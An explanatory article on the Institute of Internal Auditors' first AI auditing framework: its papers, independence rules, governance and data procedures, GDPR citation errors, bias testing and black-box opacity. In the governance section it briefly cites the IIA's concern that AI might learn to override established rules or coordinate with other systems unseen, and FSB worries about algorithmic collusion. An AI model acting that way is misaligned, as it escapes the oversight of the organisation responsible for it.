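# The Institute of Internal Auditors' First AI Auditing Framework (2017–2018)

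## What the IIA published and what it asked auditors to do

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is the international professional body for internal auditors, who work inside an organisation and check whether its governance, risk management and controls are effective. In 2017 and 2018 it published three short papers on how its members should audit their own organisations' use of artificial intelligence. The papers form the IIA's first AI auditing framework, which lists the areas an auditor should examine and pairs audit objectives with sample procedures. The IIA replaced the framework in 2024.

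The institute was founded in 1941 and is headquartered in Lake Mary, Florida. In 2017 it had more than 190,000 members in over 170 countries and territories. It also writes the Standards, the binding professional rules for internal auditors. The AI papers rely on the Standards for almost everything about how to run an audit, so they make little sense to readers who don't know those rules.

### Assurance, advice and independence

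An internal audit function is part of an organisation but independent of the managers who run it. Its head, the chief audit executive (CAE), reports to the board. The IIA's *International Standards for the Professional Practice of Internal Auditing* (2016), the edition in force when the papers came out, gives examples of what that reporting line involves: the board approves the audit plan and budget, decides on the CAE's appointment and removal, and approves the CAE's pay. A manager who dislikes a finding should therefore be unable to punish the auditors who made it.

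Much of what auditors examine consists of controls, which are actions or rules that an organisation uses to keep risks within acceptable limits. Examples include requiring two people to sign off large payments and requiring a credit-scoring model to be tested on fresh data before release.

Internal auditors do two kinds of work, assurance and advisory services. In assurance, the auditor objectively assesses whether something works as it should, using stated criteria. This generally involves three parties: the people who run the process, the auditor, and whoever will use the auditor's conclusion, often the board. The auditor decides the scope. An advisory service, which the 2016 edition calls consulting, generally involves only the auditor and the client who wants the advice, and they agree on the scope together. The auditor can counsel, train or chair a discussion, but management makes the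 decisions.

Auditing "against stated criteria" is harder with AI than with most subjects. An auditor checking expense claims has a policy to compare them with. The Standards require auditors to use the criteria that management or the board has set, if those are adequate. Otherwise, auditors must identify suitable criteria in discussion with management or the board, and these may come from internal policy, law or leading practice. In 2017 auditors could draw few criteria from law because, as the IIA noted in its second paper, no regulation anywhere dealt exclusively with AI. Auditors would often have to assess an organisation's use of AI against rules the organisation had written itself.

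The Standards bar internal auditors from assessing specific operations they were previously responsible for, and presume a loss of objectivity if an auditor gives assurance on an activity they were responsible for within the previous year. If the chief audit executive (CAE) also runs another function, a party outside internal audit must oversee any assurance work on it. Internal audit may, however, give assurance on something it once advised on, provided the advice did not impair its objectivity and the CAE chooses the auditors carefully.

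The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), which replaced these rules, explains the reasons more fully. Recent responsibility may bias an auditor's view or create a vested interest in a particular outcome, and even where it does neither, other people may think it has. The new edition keeps the distinction between assurance and advice and still bars auditors from taking over management's responsibilities. The IIA's *Two-way Mapping* (2024) shows one difference, which is that auditors may now start advisory work on their own initiative, whereas under the older text they generally waited for a client to ask.

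### The three papers and their status

All three papers are special editions of *Global Perspectives and Insights*, an IIA series, and together they run to fewer than thirty numbered pages. Part I, *Artificial Intelligence: Considerations for the Profession of Internal Auditing* (2017), is an introduction. It sets out a four-level typology of AI, lists opportunities and risks, describes internal audit's role and gives a first outline of the framework, but it contains no audit procedures. Those are in Parts II and III. Part II, *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework: Practical Applications, Part A* (2017), covers strategy, governance and data. Part III, *Practical Applications, Part B* (2018), covers ethics, the black box (a system whose internal workings its users cannot see or understand) and performance measurement. Parts II and III list no authors, only an advisory council of six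 people from IIA bodies in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Americas.

The papers carry copyright years but no months. October 2017 is a fairly secure date for Part I, because IIA Nederland, the institute's Dutch affiliate, lists it under 26 October 2017 and a later IIA brief links to a copy with that month in its file name. Part II is harder to date. It has a 2017 copyright and cites a *New York Times* article from 5 November, which suggests it came out in November or December, but IIA Nederland lists it only under 5 February 2018. Part III probably came out in January or February 2018, since the affiliate lists it under 11 February and its listings may trail the IIA's release.

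In Part I, the IIA describes AI as a broad term for technologies that make machines "smart", including machine learning, image recognition, natural-language processing and cognitive computing. It does not specify where ordinary statistical software ends and AI begins, so each audit function has to decide what counts as AI before it can say how much its organisation uses.

None of the papers is binding. According to the IIA's *Recommended Guidance*, its authoritative guidance at the time had a mandatory tier, which included the Standards, and a recommended tier, which the IIA endorsed through a formal approval process. The AI papers appear to belong to neither tier. Part I mentions the IIA's "thought leadership on AI" separately from its supplemental guidance.

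In a sidebar that appears in both Part II and Part III, the IIA writes that the procedures "do not comprise a prescribed audit plan". They are examples to help auditors find objectives and plan their work, and auditors should always adapt them to the organisation. AI audits should also conform with Standard 2200, on planning an engagement (a single audit assignment). Under that standard and related ones, the auditor must first make a preliminary assessment of the risks in the activity, then set objectives that reflect it, fix a scope and resources sufficient for those objectives, and write a work program of procedures and get it approved before the work begins. An auditor who went straight from one of the IIA's tables to the interviews would skip most of these steps.

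Part I also lists thirteen Standards that the IIA considers particularly relevant to AI, and Part II repeats the list. Most concern planning. Standard 1100, on independence and objectivity, is missing, which is odd because the papers' advice on the auditor's role depends heavily on it. The IIA added it when it reissued the list in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2023), a retrospective brief on the framework.

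### Five activities for internal audit

All three papers use the same words to describe internal audit's role, which is to help an organisation evaluate, understand and communicate how far AI will affect, for better or worse, its ability to create value in the short, medium or long term. The measure is value to the organisation. Part I's list of risks includes harm to outsiders, but as a cause of financial or reputational damage to the organisation. Elsewhere in the paper, however, the IIA adds that AI decisions must respect the organisation's ethical, social and legal responsibilities.

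From this role the IIA derives five activities, and how many apply depends on how far the organisation has gone with AI.

Part I says that every organisation's internal auditors should include AI in their risk assessment and consider whether it belongs in the audit plan. The Standards already require the CAE to base the plan on a documented risk assessment, carried out at least once a year with input from senior management and the board. Part I adds the instruction to include AI even if the organisation has not bought any. Its seven sample risks include hidden human biases and logic errors built into the technology, inadequate testing, and customers who refuse to accept the result. Two others are that an investment in AI may not pay off and that an organisation that does not invest may fall behind its rivals. A company that uses no AI therefore still has a risk to assess, though its auditors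 may reasonably decide that an audit can wait.

When an organisation is exploring AI, the IIA says internal audit should take an active part in projects from the start and offer advice. Its most important restriction is that internal audit should neither own nor be responsible for implementing AI processes, policies or procedures. Suppose a bank is building a model to score loan applicants. An auditor may point out that the test data contain almost no self-employed people and leave the project team to decide whether to act. If the auditor instead sets the pass mark for the test and signs off the release, any later audit of the model will have to review the auditor's own decisions. Part III applies the same rule to performance metrics. Auditors may advise on how to establish them and run working sessions for the people responsible, but must not set or own the metrics themselves.

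The line between advice and ownership is hard to keep in practice. An auditor who attends every project meeting for a year and whose suggestions the team always takes has shaped the system, whatever their formal role. In Part II the IIA goes further by recommending that internal audit have a representative on the senior management team, which fits poorly with the rule. The Standards give the CAE direct and unrestricted access to senior management, which is not the same as membership of the team. The papers offer no test for when advice has become ownership, so auditors have to rely on the Standards. In practice the safest course is to have different people do the later audit, which may be hard for a function with two or three staff.

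Once an organisation uses AI in its operations (the IIA's example is robotics on a production line) or in a product (a retailer that tailors its offers to each customer's purchase history), internal audit should give assurance on the algorithms and the data behind them. In Part I, that assurance covers how management handles the risks to their reliability. The matching objective in Part II is assurance over the reliability itself, which is a much larger commitment. An auditor can meet the Part I objective by checking that competent people test the model, that they record the results and that somebody acts on failures, but has to form a view on whether the model is right to meet the one in Part II.

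The IIA also asked internal audit to "ensure" that the organisation is addressing the moral and ethical issues its use of AI may raise. Taken literally, that would be management's job. The Standards more precisely require auditors to evaluate the design, implementation and effectiveness of the organisation's ethics-related objectives, programs and activities. Checking that someone is dealing with the ethical issues fits that duty without making auditors responsible for managing them.

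The last activity is assurance on governance, meaning the structures, processes and procedures used to direct, manage and monitor an organisation's AI. The IIA writes only that internal audit "can" provide this assurance. The Standards again require more, because auditors must assess whether IT governance supports the organisation's strategies and objectives, and AI is a form of IT.

These five activities gave auditors few new duties. The Standards already covered risk assessment, ethics, technology governance and the evaluation of controls over information systems. The IIA acknowledged this, writing that internal auditing "should approach AI as it approaches everything". That gave CAEs an answer to anyone who doubted that AI was internal audit's business. It also left the AI-specific content to the framework's components, which the IIA rearranged between the first and second papers.

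### Two versions of the framework

Part I has six components, all set within the organisation's AI strategy. Parts II and III have three components with seven elements under them. The table shows where each subject appears in the two layouts.

| Subject | Part I | Parts II and III |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy | Setting for the six components | Component |
| Cyber resilience | Outside the framework | Element of AI Strategy |
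| AI competencies | Outside the framework | Element of AI Strategy |
| Governance | Component | Component |
| Data architecture and infrastructure | Component | Element of Governance |
| Data quality | Component | Element of Governance |
| Measuring performance | Component | Element of Governance |
| The human factor | Component | Component |
| Ethics | No heading of its own | Element of the Human Factor |
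| The black box | Component | Element of the Human Factor |

The framework kept every subject. Strategy, previously treated as background, became a component. It now included cyber resilience (the ability to resist, react to and recover from cyberattacks) and the skills people need to work with AI, both of which Part I discusses under internal audit's role. Both data components and performance measurement moved down a level and became part of Governance.

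Part III introduces the heading Ethics, but the four questions under it are the ones Part I lists under the human factor component. The questions are whether the organisation identifies and manages the risk of unintended bias, whether tests show that results match the original objective, whether the technology can be transparent given its complexity, and whether people use the output legally, ethically and responsibly. The transparency question appears under Ethics, although the Black Box has its own element a page later. The black box also does not fit well under the human factor component, which the IIA defines by the risk of human error, because a system can be impossible to follow without anyone having made a mistake.

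The subjects are still divided between the papers according to the older layout. At the end of Part I, the IIA promised to cover governance and the two data components in Part II, and performance, the human factor and the black box in Part III. It kept to that plan after regrouping the subjects, so an auditor who wants all the Governance procedures needs two papers.

Other details suggest that the IIA changed the framework partway through the series. In an example about Facebook's advertising tools, Part II calls Ethics and Measuring Performance "components", though it has already introduced both as elements. Measuring Performance was a component in Part I, but Ethics was not a component in either version. IIA Nederland's announcement of Part II first describes the framework as having six components, then as having three components and seven elements. The IIA's 2023 brief again describes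 it as having six components.

A reference to "the IIA's AI auditing framework" from these years can therefore mean either layout. Only the three-component version comes with objectives and procedures, so it is the one an auditor can work from.

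## Auditing AI strategy, governance and data

The IIA set out its first audit procedures in four tables in Part II, which cover AI strategy, governance, data architecture and infrastructure, and data quality. In that order, the tables move from what the organisation wants from AI to the records it feeds into its systems.

### Strategy

The IIA wants business and technology leaders to write the AI strategy together, because business leaders can name the result they need and technology leaders know what the organisation's systems can do. It also says an organisation should have a working big data strategy before it considers AI. That was reasonable advice for a company training a model on its own records, but it fits less well when a company buys a finished AI product and needs no large data store.

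The auditor first checks whether the organisation has a written AI strategy. If it does, the auditor verifies that the strategy states the intended results and outlines how the organisation will achieve them. For the bank that is building a model to score loan applicants, "use AI to improve lending" would be too vague to check, whereas the auditor could check a plan to cut the average decision time from five days to one with no rise in defaults.

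The next objective is that the organisation has enough staff and money to carry out the strategy. The procedure is not enough to test this, because the auditor only reviews how management works out its needs. Even if that process is sensible, the board could still halve the resulting budget. To meet the objective, an auditor would also have to compare the approved budget and the filled posts with the plan.

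The auditor also reviews any existing assessment of the threats and opportunities AI presents. If the organisation has no such assessment, the auditor recommends how it could plan to identify those threats and opportunities. The IIA words this objective as advice rather than assurance, which makes sense because there may be no assessment to test yet.

### Skills and suppliers

The IIA expected organisations to need people who understand AI even if tools such as Google's AutoML, a machine-learning program that builds others, let them create AI systems without experts. It said that the board, senior management, operational staff, oversight functions such as compliance, and internal auditors should all know how AI works and understand its risks and opportunities. Operational staff, oversight functions and internal auditors should also be able to tell whether AI's outcomes are as expected and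 to recommend or take corrective action.

Under the matching procedures in the governance table, the auditor interviews people with AI responsibilities, reads their job descriptions and verifies that they have the qualifications they claim. This would expose an unqualified appointment, but it reveals little about whether someone can spot a wrong result. The auditor would learn more from a short exercise, such as giving loan officers twenty scored applications, two of them plainly wrong, and seeing who notices. The IIA also wants anyone responsible for ethics to be independent of the AI activity.

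Outside suppliers are harder to assess. The IIA writes that internal audit should be able to determine whether they are competent, but none of its tables has a procedure for doing so. The closest it comes is a quoted passage in which the US Food and Drug Administration recommends that medical device makers audit how developers of off-the-shelf software design and build their products. A bank could do the same if the supplier gave the bank's auditors access.

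In the EU, Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) obliges a company that processes personal data for another to allow audits and inspections by its client or by an auditor the client appoints (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). But the article concerns data protection, so it may not give an auditor access to the supplier's tests of its model.

The shortage of skills extended beyond small audit functions. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, published *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Financial Services* in November 2017. Industry representatives told the FSB that they found effective audits difficult, partly because they lacked in-house staff who understood the models. The FSB also noted heavy reliance on a few outside developers, and said that several regulators considered final responsibility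 to always stay with the regulated firm.

### Cyber resilience

In Part I, the IIA gives internal audit four tasks in cyber resilience:

- give assurance over the organisation's readiness for cyber threats and its response to them
- tell executive management and the board how large the risk is and what the organisation is doing about it
- work with IT and others to ensure that effective defenses and responses are in place
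- help everyone involved to communicate and coordinate

In Part II, the IIA turned two of these tasks into an objective, to provide assurance over readiness for and response to cyber threats, and a procedure, to work with IT to ensure that defenses are effective, using an established cybersecurity framework. This is one of the weakest pairings in the paper, because working with IT doesn't produce a finding, and an auditor who has helped put defenses in place would later be assessing their own work. A simulated attack or a recovery drill would give the board better evidence.

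The table on data architecture also covers cyber resilience, but with different procedures. The auditor audits the organisation's big data using a separate IIA guide, assesses its preparation for new technology rules such as the GDPR, and assesses whether its disaster recovery protocols include AI failures. The IIA counts a breakdown of the controls that keep AI within the organisation's rules as one such failure. If the bank's model starts approving every applicant on a Friday evening, the protocols should make clear who can switch it off and how staff will decide on loans without it. Recovery may also depend on other firms. The FSB warned that if many financial firms switched off their AI systems at the same time, they might have to coordinate to restart them.

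### Roles in governance

For governance, the IIA uses the three lines of defense model, which divides risk work among operational managers, oversight functions and internal audit. The IIA also includes the parties above and outside those lines.

| Party | Role in AI | What internal audit should do |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Issue research and guidance; set and enforce rules | Follow their work and advise management and the board on it |
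| Board | Has ultimate oversight; helps define the strategy | Provide assurance and help the board prepare for its role |
| Senior management | Defines the strategy with the board; sets objectives and plans | Advise, and have a representative on the team |
| First line: operational managers | Own and manage AI risks from day to day | Assess their policies and procedures |
| Second line: compliance, ethics, risk management, privacy and security | Oversee particular AI risks | Assess their policies and procedures |
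| Third line: internal audit | Provides independent assurance | |
| External auditors | Will probably focus on algorithms that materially affect the financial statements | Understand their role |

In the bank, the lending managers own the risk that the AI model will approve bad loans or refuse good ones. The compliance and risk teams oversee how the managers handle that risk, and internal audit checks both groups. The three lines of defense don't include the supplier, who may understand a system the bank has bought better than anyone at the bank, though the IIA quotes the FSB's warning that such suppliers may escape supervision or not know the relevant law.

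### Governance procedures

The first objective in the governance table is to provide assurance that governance structures exist, are documented and work as designed. The procedures are to review the business model, the organisational structure and the policies that assign AI roles. An auditor could complete these reviews without learning whether the structures work as designed, for example whether any committee had met.

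The audit trail, the record a system keeps of its activity, should contain enough information for someone to understand "what AI decisions were made, and why". The IIA tells auditors to review the trail and determine whether it does. At the bank, an auditor might pick thirty refused applications and try to reconstruct each decision from the data supplied, the model version, the score, the cut-off and any human override. This would establish what happened and part of the reason, such as that an applicant scored 540 and needed 600, but the auditor might still not know why the model produced 540. The FSB found many machine-learning models "difficult or impossible to interpret", and even a perfect log of such a model's decisions would not meet the IIA's objective.

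The auditor also determines whether policies provide for periodic "what if" analysis, which the IIA says is meant to find out whether someone could use the AI for malicious or criminal ends, or whether it could cause unintended harm. The IIA also asks those responsible for governance to consider that AI might learn to override established rules, or that several systems might learn to work together without the organisation's knowledge. The FSB raised a related concern that trading algorithms might interact in ways that would count as collusion if people did it. Beyond checking the policy, an auditor should ask to see the latest analysis and what the organisation changed because of it.

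The most practical procedures check whether employees follow the policies. The auditor watches them carry out AI procedures, follows up helpline reports of non-compliance or malicious activity, and interviews a random sample of employees about the rules. Random selection prevents managers from choosing their best-informed people, though knowing the rules doesn't prove that employees follow them. The auditor also reviews who may use the system and tests the access controls, for example by trying to change the bank's cut-off score from an ordinary loan officer's account. The IIA gives no sample sizes or pass marks for these procedures, so auditors have to set their own.

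### Early involvement and independence

The IIA advises auditors to join AI projects from the start, and its strategy table makes this an objective, with attendance at project team meetings as the procedure. This is good advice because a bank can easily add an audit trail while designing a model, but may have to rebuild the system to add one later. If the trail was left out, an auditor who joins after the launch can only report that the information is missing.

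Part I bars internal auditors from taking responsibility for implementing AI, which the IIA says protects their independence from both actual and apparent impairment. Part II does not repeat this rule beside the advice on meetings. It also permits "blended" services, which combine advice and assurance, without explaining how to keep the two apart.

An auditor can attend meetings under the rule as long as other people make the decisions. Even then, a project team may take the auditor's silence for approval, and an auditor who attended the design meetings may be slow to report a flaw in the design. Minutes that record the auditor's advice separately from management's decisions would help a later reviewer judge whether the auditor stayed out of those decisions.

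A seat for internal audit on the senior management team is harder to defend. According to the IIA, that team works with the board to define the AI strategy, which is the first thing internal audit should examine. A chief audit executive who votes for the strategy has a stake in it, but the rule in Part I covers only implementation, so it doesn't clearly apply. The recommendation is easier to accept if "represented" means attending and advising without a vote, but the IIA doesn't say so.

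### Legal criteria

In 2017, when no regulation dealt specifically with AI, the IIA advised organisations to ask whether their AI followed the spirit as well as the letter of existing laws. The EU has since passed the AI Act, which the European Commission describes on its *AI Act* page as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. Most of the Act's rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring will apply from December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2028, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

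The IIA singled out two existing laws, a US law on health information and the GDPR, which was due to take effect in May 2018. It took its summary of the GDPR from an annex to the FSB's report, and two of the summary's four article numbers are wrong.

The first error is that both the FSB and the IIA cite Article 11 for a right to "an explanation of the decision reached" after an algorithmic assessment. In the Official Journal of the European Union, Article 11 covers processing that does not require an organisation to identify anyone. The quoted wording appears to come from Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble. Recitals help courts interpret an EU law but do not create rights by themselves. Article 22 provides for human intervention and a chance to contest decisions based solely on automated processing, but does not mention an explanation. Articles 13 to 15 do require organisations to give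 people "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The other error concerns sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin. The IIA, following the FSB, cites Article 24 for the rule that decisions shall not be based on these special categories. That rule is in Article 22(4), which allows exceptions for explicit consent and for substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. Article 24 covers an organisation's general responsibility for complying with the regulation. The IIA correctly cites Article 9 for the ban on processing special categories, but leaves out that article's ten exceptions.

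The IIA also left out two notes in which the FSB had qualified its summary. One mentions the exceptions and a dispute among scholars over whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation after a decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it does not, while Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that in effect it does. The other note refers to Articles 13 to 15. Without these notes, auditors could mistake a contested right for a settled one. If the bank's auditors reported a failure to explain a refused loan as a breach of Article 11, its lawyers could dismiss the finding at once. Auditors should take legal criteria from the law itself and get advice where its meaning is disputed.

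### Data

The IIA expected an organisation's data architecture for AI to be much the same as its architecture for big data. The architecture includes how people find and retrieve data, who owns it, and how the organisation protects it from collection to destruction.

One audit objective in the framework is to evaluate the data taxonomy, the agreed scheme of names and categories, for quality, completeness and consistent use. If a bank's mortgage division records self-employment as an occupation and its credit card division records it as a type of income, a model trained on both may treat similar customers differently. The framework's procedure is to assess whether the taxonomy is robust enough for the size and complexity of the AI activities. This would not reveal inconsistent use, which the auditor could find only by comparing records from the two divisions.

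The procedure on capacity has a similar gap. The auditor is meant to establish that the infrastructure can cope with the size and complexity of the planned AI. The procedure is to assess whether it can handle both structured data (in standard formats) and unstructured data (such as social media posts), but infrastructure that handles both may still be too small.

To check data quality, the auditor obtains a sample of the raw data that go into the AI. The IIA does not explain what to do with the sample. At the bank, the obvious step is to compare each record with the original loan application.

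The auditor also verifies that the organisation compares the AI's outcomes with what actually happened, and that it has policies for monitoring, escalating and correcting any inconsistencies. This is probably the best procedure in Part II, because it tests the system against evidence from outside it. If applicants whom the model rated as safe often default, the model is wrong, however good its documentation. In lending, the method can't detect wrongful refusals, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Good results may also reflect favourable economic conditions. The FSB noted that firms were training many models in a period of low volatility, and that such models might perform poorly in a downturn.

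The clearest mismatch between objective and procedure concerns completeness. The objective is assurance that aggregated data are complete, but the procedure is to verify that the organisation has policies to limit bias in its data inputs. Incompleteness and bias are different problems, and a policy on one is not evidence about the other. If a faulty transfer drops 3,000 of the bank's 50,000 loan records, a bias policy won't reveal the loss, but comparing the number of records before and after the transfer will. All 50,000 records may also arrive safely and still reflect years of unfair lending. The two problems can overlap, for instance if the missing records all come from one poor district.

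The procedures in the completeness row do not test completeness. An auditor can partly fill this gap with the procedures in the next row of the table, which are to review AI metrics and assess whether decision-makers received and considered explanations of material exceptions in the data. Lesedi Lesetedi, a member of the advisory council, notes in a sidebar to the IIA's paper that procedures for data architecture and data quality may overlap.

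### Documents and operation

Auditors distinguish between checking that an organisation has designed a control and checking that the control works. The table sorts Part II's main procedures on that basis.

| Area | Checks on documents and design | Checks on operation |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Written strategy; process for setting staff and budget; assessments of threats | None |
| Governance | Structure and roles; job descriptions; policies on risk, access and "what if" analysis | Audit trails; observation of employees; helpline reports; interviews; tests of access controls |
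| Data architecture | Recovery protocols; preparation for new rules; taxonomy | Capacity of the infrastructure, if the auditor tests it |
| Data quality | Policies on accuracy, input bias and inconsistent outcomes | Sample of raw data; validation of outcomes; use of the reconciliation framework; responses to exceptions |

Attending project meetings and working with IT on defenses are in neither column, because they are forms of participation and not checks.

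The document checks are worth doing first because they take little effort and supply the criteria for later tests. An auditor can't establish that employees follow a policy that doesn't exist. But these checks are also easy to pass, since an organisation can write a policy quickly. The operational checks are stronger, but they concern the people, records and data around the AI. No procedure in Part II has the auditor run test cases through the system and observe what it does.

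### The Facebook example

Part II ends its discussion of data with a timeline of Facebook's troubles. In late 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that advertisers could use Facebook's targeting tools to exclude people of certain races, a possible breach of US housing and civil rights rules. In September 2017 it reported that advertisers could also target people who described themselves as haters of ethnic groups. The timeline also includes divisive advertisements bought through fake accounts based in Russia, which Facebook said had reached as many as 126 million Americans.

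Facebook's system had created the hateful categories automatically. According to BuzzFeed News' *Sheryl Sandberg Says She's "Disgusted" By Hateful Ad Targeting*, some users had typed "Jew hater" as their field of study, and the system had turned the phrase into a targeting option covering 2,274 people. Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, admitted that the company had been unprepared for such abuse. A "what if" analysis should consider this sort of misuse.

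On 20 September 2017 Sandberg announced three corrective actions, which Fortune (2017) also reported. The IIA assigned each to a part of its framework:

- Clearer advertising policies and tighter enforcement belong to Governance, which should establish who is accountable for enforcement.
- More human review of automated processes belongs to Ethics, which covers whether results match the original objective and whether people use the output responsibly.
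- A program encouraging users to report abuse belongs to Measuring Performance, because such reports help management to monitor its AI.

The mapping is plausible but incomplete. The categories came from unchecked text that users had entered, which is a data quality problem, but the IIA assigns nothing to that element. It also omits cyber resilience, which it considers to include misuse of an organisation's own AI, even though it cites the Facebook case as an example of cyber resilience earlier in the paper.

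The IIA's account also ends with Facebook's promises. Reuters reported in Fortune's *Facebook Suspends Ad Targeting That Allows for Discrimination* (2017) that in November ProPublica bought discriminatory housing advertisements and got them past Facebook's review process, despite the company's claims months earlier. On 29 November Facebook said it was temporarily disabling advertisers' ability to exclude racial groups. An auditor who checked only that Facebook had a review process would have missed the failure, which ProPublica found by submitting advertisements the process should have stopped.

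## Auditing bias, opacity and performance

Part III sets out seven objectives in three tables, on ethics, the black box and performance measurement. Most objectives have a single procedure. These tables deal more directly with what a model does than the tables in Part II do, but they are shorter and vaguer.

### Bias

The first ethics objective is assurance that the outcomes of an organisation's AI activities are "free from unintended biases". The IIA has the auditor compare the intended results, meaning the strategic objectives, with the actual results and, if they differ, determine whether bias is the cause.

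No auditor could give the assurance this objective requires, because nobody can show that a system's outcomes are completely free of bias. The IIA's 2024 framework uses the more modest term "reasonable assurance". The objective also doesn't cover intentional bias, such as a manager deliberately tuning a model against one group of customers, although the IIA mentions intentional bias earlier in Part III.

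The IIA doesn't explain how to do the last step. If a lender's defaults rise above its target, the cause could be a recession or a faulty data feed as easily as bias, and the auditor has no method for telling them apart.

One problem is that the IIA uses "bias" in two senses. The *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the word's formal statistical sense from its wider legal and normative senses. The IIA's main example is statistical. A lender's model rates a customer as low risk because of a long repayment record, but the customer has been relying on tax benefits that are about to expire to pay their mortgages. The model will misjudge everyone in that position, regardless of who they are. The IIA's other examples, including software that showed bias when predicting future criminals, concern unfair treatment.

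Comparing a model's actual results with its intended results will probably reveal inaccuracy, but it can fail to reveal bias, because a model can achieve its intended results while treating one group unfairly.

### An invented example

The lender and figures in this example are invented. The lender's objective is that no more than 5% of approved loans default. It receives 500 applications from each of two groups, and 400 applicants in each group would repay.

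| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Applicants who would repay | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Approved, and would repay | 380 | 300 | 680 |
| Approved, and would default | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| All approved | 400 | 315 | 715 |
| Defaults as a share of approved loans | 5.0% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 20 (5%) | 100 (25%) | 120 (15%) |

An auditor following Part III compares the target default rate of 5% with the actual rate of 4.9%, finds no variance and stops. Yet the model refused one in four creditworthy applicants in group B and only one in 20 in group A. Calculating the default rate for each group separately would not have revealed this difference, because the two rates are almost the same.

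A real auditor could not fill in the last row of the table, because lenders rarely learn whether refused applicants would have repaid. The auditor can still see that the model approved 80% of group A and 63% of group B. That gap is a good reason to investigate but does not prove bias, because real groups may differ in their ability to repay.

The lender could learn more by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and tracking their repayments, though some would default. A cheaper but weaker check is to see how refused applicants fared with loans from other lenders. Both checks require knowing which group each applicant belongs to, and the lender may not have that information.

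The simplest fix is to change the objectives. If the lender also set a limit on the difference in approval rates between groups, the IIA's comparison would show a variance.

### What people make of the output

The second ethics objective is that the organisation can "make meaning" of AI outputs. The IIA took the idea from the consultancy McKinsey. In McKinsey's example, a machine may make some diagnoses more accurately than a person, but nurses, doctors and therapists have to help patients understand the implications. The audit procedure is to review the outputs and the meaning people derived from them.

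How people interpret a model's output is worth auditing because they can misuse an accurate model by misreading it. At the invented lender, one loan officer might treat a score just below the cut-off as a final refusal, while another treats it as a reason to ask for more documents. But the IIA gives no criterion for a correct interpretation. An auditor would have to take one from the model's documentation, then review a set of past decisions with the officers and ask how they interpreted each score.

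Neither ethics procedure tests whether people use the output legally, ethically and responsibly, although the IIA lists that question under the same heading.

### The black box

The objective is to assess the organisation's understanding of "black box data". The IIA defines this as the underlying algorithms, internal functions or mechanisms that enable AI, although these are not data in the usual sense. The auditor reviews the policies and procedures for developing AI to verify that the organisation has identified its black box data, then interviews the people responsible for AI outcomes to verify that they understand it and could explain it.

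Listing the systems that are hard to explain is a sensible start, but the interview is more of a problem. The IIA quotes a dictionary that defines a black box as something with "mysterious or unknown internal functions", so a system that someone could explain fully would not be a black box. The auditor also needs to know enough about the model to recognise a fluent but wrong explanation.

The IIA also does not suggest what should happen if nobody can explain the system. Its introduction to Part III quotes the AI Now Institute, a research institute at New York University that had proposed a drastic answer. Campolo and colleagues, writing for the institute, recommended that core public agencies in fields such as criminal justice, healthcare and welfare stop using black box systems. At a minimum, they wanted the systems open to public auditing, testing and review. The recommendation covered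 systems licensed from outside vendors. An agency's staff may be unable to explain such a system to an interviewer because the vendor keeps the details secret.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, summarises milder options in guidance from international insurance supervisors. The supervisors suggest that insurers consider a simpler model where the risks are high or the tools for explaining a model are limited. For highly complex systems that insurers cannot explain as well as they would like, the supervisors suggest extra safeguards such as human oversight. An auditor could check that management had made such a choice and recorded its reasons.

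Part III opens with a proposal by some academics to fit robots with an "ethical black box", modelled on aircraft recorders, to store their decisions, the basis for them and the information from their sensors. The name is confusing because this kind of black box would make a robot easier to investigate, not harder. It has more in common with the audit trail in Part II than with anything in the black box table.

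### The four types of AI

The IIA's account of where opacity comes from is misleading. In Part I, the IIA borrowed a typology from Arend Hintze, an AI researcher at Michigan State University. Hintze (2016), in *The four types of AI*, sorts machines by what they can represent:

- Type I, reactive machines, respond only to the present situation, and always in the same way. His main example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer.
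- Type II, machines with limited memory, also use recent observations, as a self-driving car does when it tracks the speed of other cars.
- Type III machines would have a theory of mind, meaning that they would understand that others have thoughts and feelings.
- Type IV machines would be self-aware.

The IIA illustrates the difference with a pedestrian in the road. A Type II car avoids the pedestrian as an obstacle. A Type III car would understand that the pedestrian expects it to stop, and a Type IV car would stop because it would want the same in the pedestrian's place.

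According to the IIA, most smart machines in 2017 belonged to Types I and II, and algorithms would become less transparent as organisations advanced to Types III and IV. An auditor who believed this would have concluded that the black box was a problem for the future. The IIA also changed its definitions in the passage on the black box, where it described Types III and IV as machines that "can learn on their own or communicate with each other". Ordinary machine-learning models already learned from data in 2017, although they had no theory of mind.

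Hintze does not discuss opacity. His Type I, the simplest of the four types, includes AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, which evaluates positions with a neural network. Such networks are among the hardest models to explain, so even a Type I system can be opaque.

In November 2017 the FSB reported that lenders' credit scores based on machine learning were generally harder to explain to consumers, auditors and supervisors. In the report's press release, FSB (2017) warned that a lack of interpretability or auditability could become a "macro-level risk". The IIA drew on the report for Part II. Part I mentions "new, complicated, and opaque algorithms" in its passage on cyber resilience, but doesn't link them to any type of AI. Auditors can ignore the typology and ask, for each system in use, whether anyone can give the reasons for a particular decision.

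### How far explanations can be trusted

Lenders now often answer that question with attribution methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to a score. The two best known are SHAP, which divides the score among the inputs using a rule from game theory, and LIME, which makes small changes to a case and fits a simple model to the results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that explanation techniques can be inaccurate, unstable or misleading.

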